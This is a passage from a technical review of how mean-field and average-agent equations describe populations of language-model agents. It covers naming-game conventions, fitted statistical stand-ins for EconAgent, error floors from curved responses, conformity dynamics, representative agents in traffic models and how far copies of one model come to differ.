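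Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the same game with two names. There are 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters, so they stored the model's choice probabilities for each one and ran the simulations from the table. The results agreed closely with those from direct calls. They also wrote an equation for the share x_k of agents with memory k:

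dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. This is a distribution model in which an agent's memory takes the place of its type.

In small populations, chance in a few early matches could determine which name won. Above a critical size, the same name won every time the population reached agreement, as the equation predicts. The critical size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of names. Below it, the equation can't give the probability of each outcome, but simulations that use the table can estimate it with little compute.

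The table works only for small problems. Some of Ashery and colleagues' experiments use ten names, so the table would have to cover about ten billion possible memories.

### Fitting a cheap stand-in

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces the table with a statistical rule that has 2 to 12 parameters. The modeller fits the rule to a few hundred to a few thousand decisions collected from the language model, then simulates any number of agents that follow it.

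The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin's stand-in for the language model uses a logistic curve with six coefficients for each of these two decisions. Collecting 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.44, and collecting 6,000 cost $0.67.

Before fitting anything, Itkin checks whether a result depends on how the agents behave. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Households that decide whether to work by tossing a coin produce a correlation of −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of workers. Reproducing Okun's law is therefore not evidence that the agents behave realistically.

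EconAgent's Phillips curve, a negative relation between unemployment and inflation, does depend on behaviour. The published correlation is −0.619. The stand-ins gave −0.73 when the prompt had asked DeepSeek to reason before answering and −0.43 when it hadn't, so the result also depends on the prompt. Other models gave −0.78 and −0.84. These correlations are predictions, because Itkin fitted the stand-ins only to individual decisions. Itkin doesn't claim to reproduce the published number reliably.

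### One signal for everyone, or one each

A modeller who has fitted the agents may not need to simulate them. The average model predicts the average response of a very large population to a signal, such as the inflation rate. Its accuracy depends mainly on whether all the agents see the same signal.

Suppose they do, and agent i's state xᵢ, such as its savings, changes according to

next xᵢ = axᵢ + f(g) + ξᵢ

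where ξᵢ is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Averaging over all N agents gives

next mean = a × mean + f(g) + average of the ξᵢ

The term f(g) is the same number for every agent, so averaging leaves it unchanged, however nonlinear f is. The only error is noise from the finite number of agents. The sum of N independent terms, each with variance s², has variance Ns², so their average has standard deviation s/√N.

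The argument requires a to be the same for every agent. If each agent has its own aᵢ, the average of aᵢxᵢ is the product of the two means plus cov(aᵢ, xᵢ). A similar covariance is why one equation was not enough for players who switch at different rates. Such a covariance doesn't shrink as the population grows.

Now suppose each agent sees its own version of the signal, g + δᵢ, where the errors δᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Applied to A, the Jensen formula leaves the average model with an error of about

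½|A″|σ²

however many agents there are, where A″ is the curvature of A at g. A finite population adds a random error, because the δᵢ don't cancel exactly. Its standard deviation is about |A′|σ/√N, where A′ is the slope at g, and it is as large as the floor when

N* = 4A′²/(A″²σ²)

Beyond N*, adding agents hardly improves the accuracy of the average model. If the response A is linear, its second derivative A″ is zero, and the error keeps falling as 1/√N even with private signals.

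Suppose agents respond by the logit curve, the signal is 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is 0.105 and the curvature is −0.080, so the floor is 0.010 and N* is about 28. With 10,000 agents, the sampling error is only about 0.0005, but the average model still overstates the response by about 0.010. At a signal of zero, the logit curve has no curvature, so the floor would be zero.

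Agents may also share errors with part of the population, as when a social network shows each interest group its own feed. With B groups there are only B independent errors, so B replaces N in the formulas. Adding agents to existing groups then no longer improves the average model, even with a linear response. Itkin addresses this by using a separate average for each group.

### How soon the average stops improving

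Itkin applied these formulas to DeepSeek's fitted responses. The spending response was almost a straight line, with an N* of about 25,000. The work response levelled off at strong signals, which gave an N* of about 29 and an error floor of 0.018. In simulations with private signals, the error for the work decision stayed near 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, while the error for spending kept falling.

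Itkin had predicted that both errors would fall and identified the curvature only after the work prediction failed. The same curvature then explained a second failed prediction without further fitting. For a straight-line response, going from 5 groups to 80 should cut the error by a factor of 4. For the work response, the formula predicted a reduction by a factor of 2.0, and the simulations showed 1.93.

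N* is only a rough guide. For the work response, it is about 140 when read from the simulated errors instead of the fitted curve. Across 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies, N* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000.

Itkin proves the 1/√N result for agents whose states follow the equation above. The formula for private and group signals is exact for linear responses and approximate for curved ones, so ½|A″|σ² is accurate only when σ is small. Itkin also proposes, as an unproven organising heuristic, that the total error is at most the sum of three parts, which come from who interacts with whom, how much agents remember, and the curvature of their responses. Itkin wrote down predictions before the tests but made them public together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm the order.

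The formulas also give the error of a single step, which can build up over a run. If each step multiplies any existing difference by a factor L < 1, an error of ε per step adds up to at most ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a floor of 0.018 could become 0.18. If steps enlarge differences, as they do near a tipping point, this limit doesn't apply, and a small floor could determine where the population ends up.

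### Testing mean-field models on language-model populations

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found populations that an average-agent model describes well. They gave copies of one model a choice between two opinions. At each step, one random agent saw all the others' opinions and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed

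P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

where β measures conformity and h is the model's own bias. This is the logit curve with a precision of 2β, so the agents act like logit players in a coordination game.

The equilibrium equation, m = tanh(β(m + h)), has two stable solutions if β is above 1 and the bias h is small enough (below about 0.27 for β = 2). A population can then stay on the opinion its members are biased against. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by starting populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model. The equation correctly separated the pairs for which populations stayed there from those for which they moved to the favoured side.

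Adding agents can change how each one responds, and therefore β, as well as reducing the noise. According to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), populations of a given model stop reaching agreement beyond a critical size. The equation can't explain this with a fixed β, since it does not contain N. Itkin measured β at different sizes and found that for some models it falls as N grows, because they are poor at spotting a narrow majority in a long list of opinions. When the prompt included a count of each side, β for GPT-4o stopped falling.

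Qian's results were less favourable to mean-field theory. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions arranged in a row. The reward was highest at position 12, where it was 12g, and position 0 gave a control bonus γ. Agents also received a small reward for being near others. A mean-field law predicted that the population's average distance from position 0 would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The law applies only if V stays well above zero, and Qian set the minimum at 5.31 before the experiment.

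V never exceeded 4.85 in any of the 72 runs, and its median was zero. The agents nearly always gathered in one place. In the three conditions where γ was larger than 12g, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of all eight runs. In the other six conditions, most runs ended near position 12. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, seven runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0, a difference due only to chance.

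Qian had tried twice before with a much smaller model. In one attempt, noise hid any effect of the reward, and in the other, the agents scattered almost at random. No population met the law's assumptions, so Qian calls the law "retired, not falsified". The main experiment used one model and small populations, and larger or more varied populations might behave differently.

The experiment is evidence against a smooth response to incentives, but not against averaging. In all nine conditions, a single average agent that compared γ with 12g would pick the place where most runs ended. The law failed because it assumed a lasting spread among agents, which these copies did not have. De Marzo and colleagues' equation, which is a mean-field model, also predicts sudden jumps between outcomes.

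### One agent for each class of travellers

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) average over travellers from the start by using one language-model agent for each group of travellers who make the same trip and have similar profiles, such as income. Earlier traffic simulations called a language model once for every traveller on every simulated day. Each group's agent keeps a probability for each route, and the simulation uses these probabilities as the shares of the group on each route.

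After each simulated day, the language model reads a description of the journeys and names the routes to use more often. A fixed formula then raises those routes' probabilities by an amount that shrinks over time. On three road networks, traffic came close to the equilibrium in which nobody can save time by switching routes. When the model set the new probabilities itself, traffic kept fluctuating.

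The shrinking steps guarantee that changes die away, so the stability is weak evidence that real drivers would settle. Traffic settling near the equilibrium is stronger evidence, because that required the model to produce suitable routes. The method is a distribution model with one strategy per class, so it leaves out differences between travellers in the same class. If those travellers learned separately, their habits would diverge, which can slow changes in the average, as it does in Cross learning.

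*APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses many representatives instead of one per class. It queries the language model for selected agents and estimates the rest from the most similar queried agents. It always queries the most unusual agents, because their neighbours predict them poorly. It also queries a random sample of the estimated agents and uses the errors to correct the population totals. In a simulation of public opinion with 10 million agents and eight rounds, this cut the number of calls from 80 million to about 210,000. The errors measure how well the method matches a full language-model simulation, which may itself match people poorly.

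### Whether copies of one model differ

Copies of a model start with the same rule for choosing. In the naming game they differ only in what they remember, and those differences disappear once all the copies use the same name. Copies can also develop lasting differences. Qian ran betting markets in which two agents had identical information, and in two of the four markets with usable results, they ended with clearly unequal wealth. The agents often bet everything, so if they happened to bet differently in one round, one of them could be ruined permanently.

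*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* reports a similar result for ten identical agents moving around a simulated space, whose behaviour and memories diverged as they met different neighbours. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), agents working alone showed almost no such differentiation, and groups of different models developed more of it than groups of copies of one model.

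Copies of a language model differ much less in their preferences than people do. In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), 540 agents drew on a shared stock of materials and then filled in a schedule like the one Fischbacher and Gächter gave to students in Zurich. On three models, 92%, 100% and 95% of the agents were of the same type, taking more when others took more. None of these agents was a free rider, compared with 23% of the students.

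The comparison is weak because the two games differed. The simulation also mistakenly granted every request in full, so taking more could not hurt other agents and free-riding was impossible. Even so, 22–32% of the agents that needed a minimum income to survive went bankrupt by taking too little, which suggests they followed the story in the prompt more closely than the actual payoffs.

Giving each copy of a language model a different character in its prompt may do little to make the population heterogeneous. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), assigned roles made individual agents change their beliefs more often but shifted the population's consensus far less than mixing different models did. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language-model agents drift towards an average persona, so they can match the typical human response without matching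 the variation among people. A simulation of a thousand such agents may therefore be close to an average-agent model of people.

Flint and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues, and Qian each tested populations in which every agent was a copy of the same model. Their results don't show how well a mean-field equation would work for a mixture of models with different biases and memories. Itkin's measurements suggest that one fitted curve would not be enough, because the curvature of the response varied so much from model to model.
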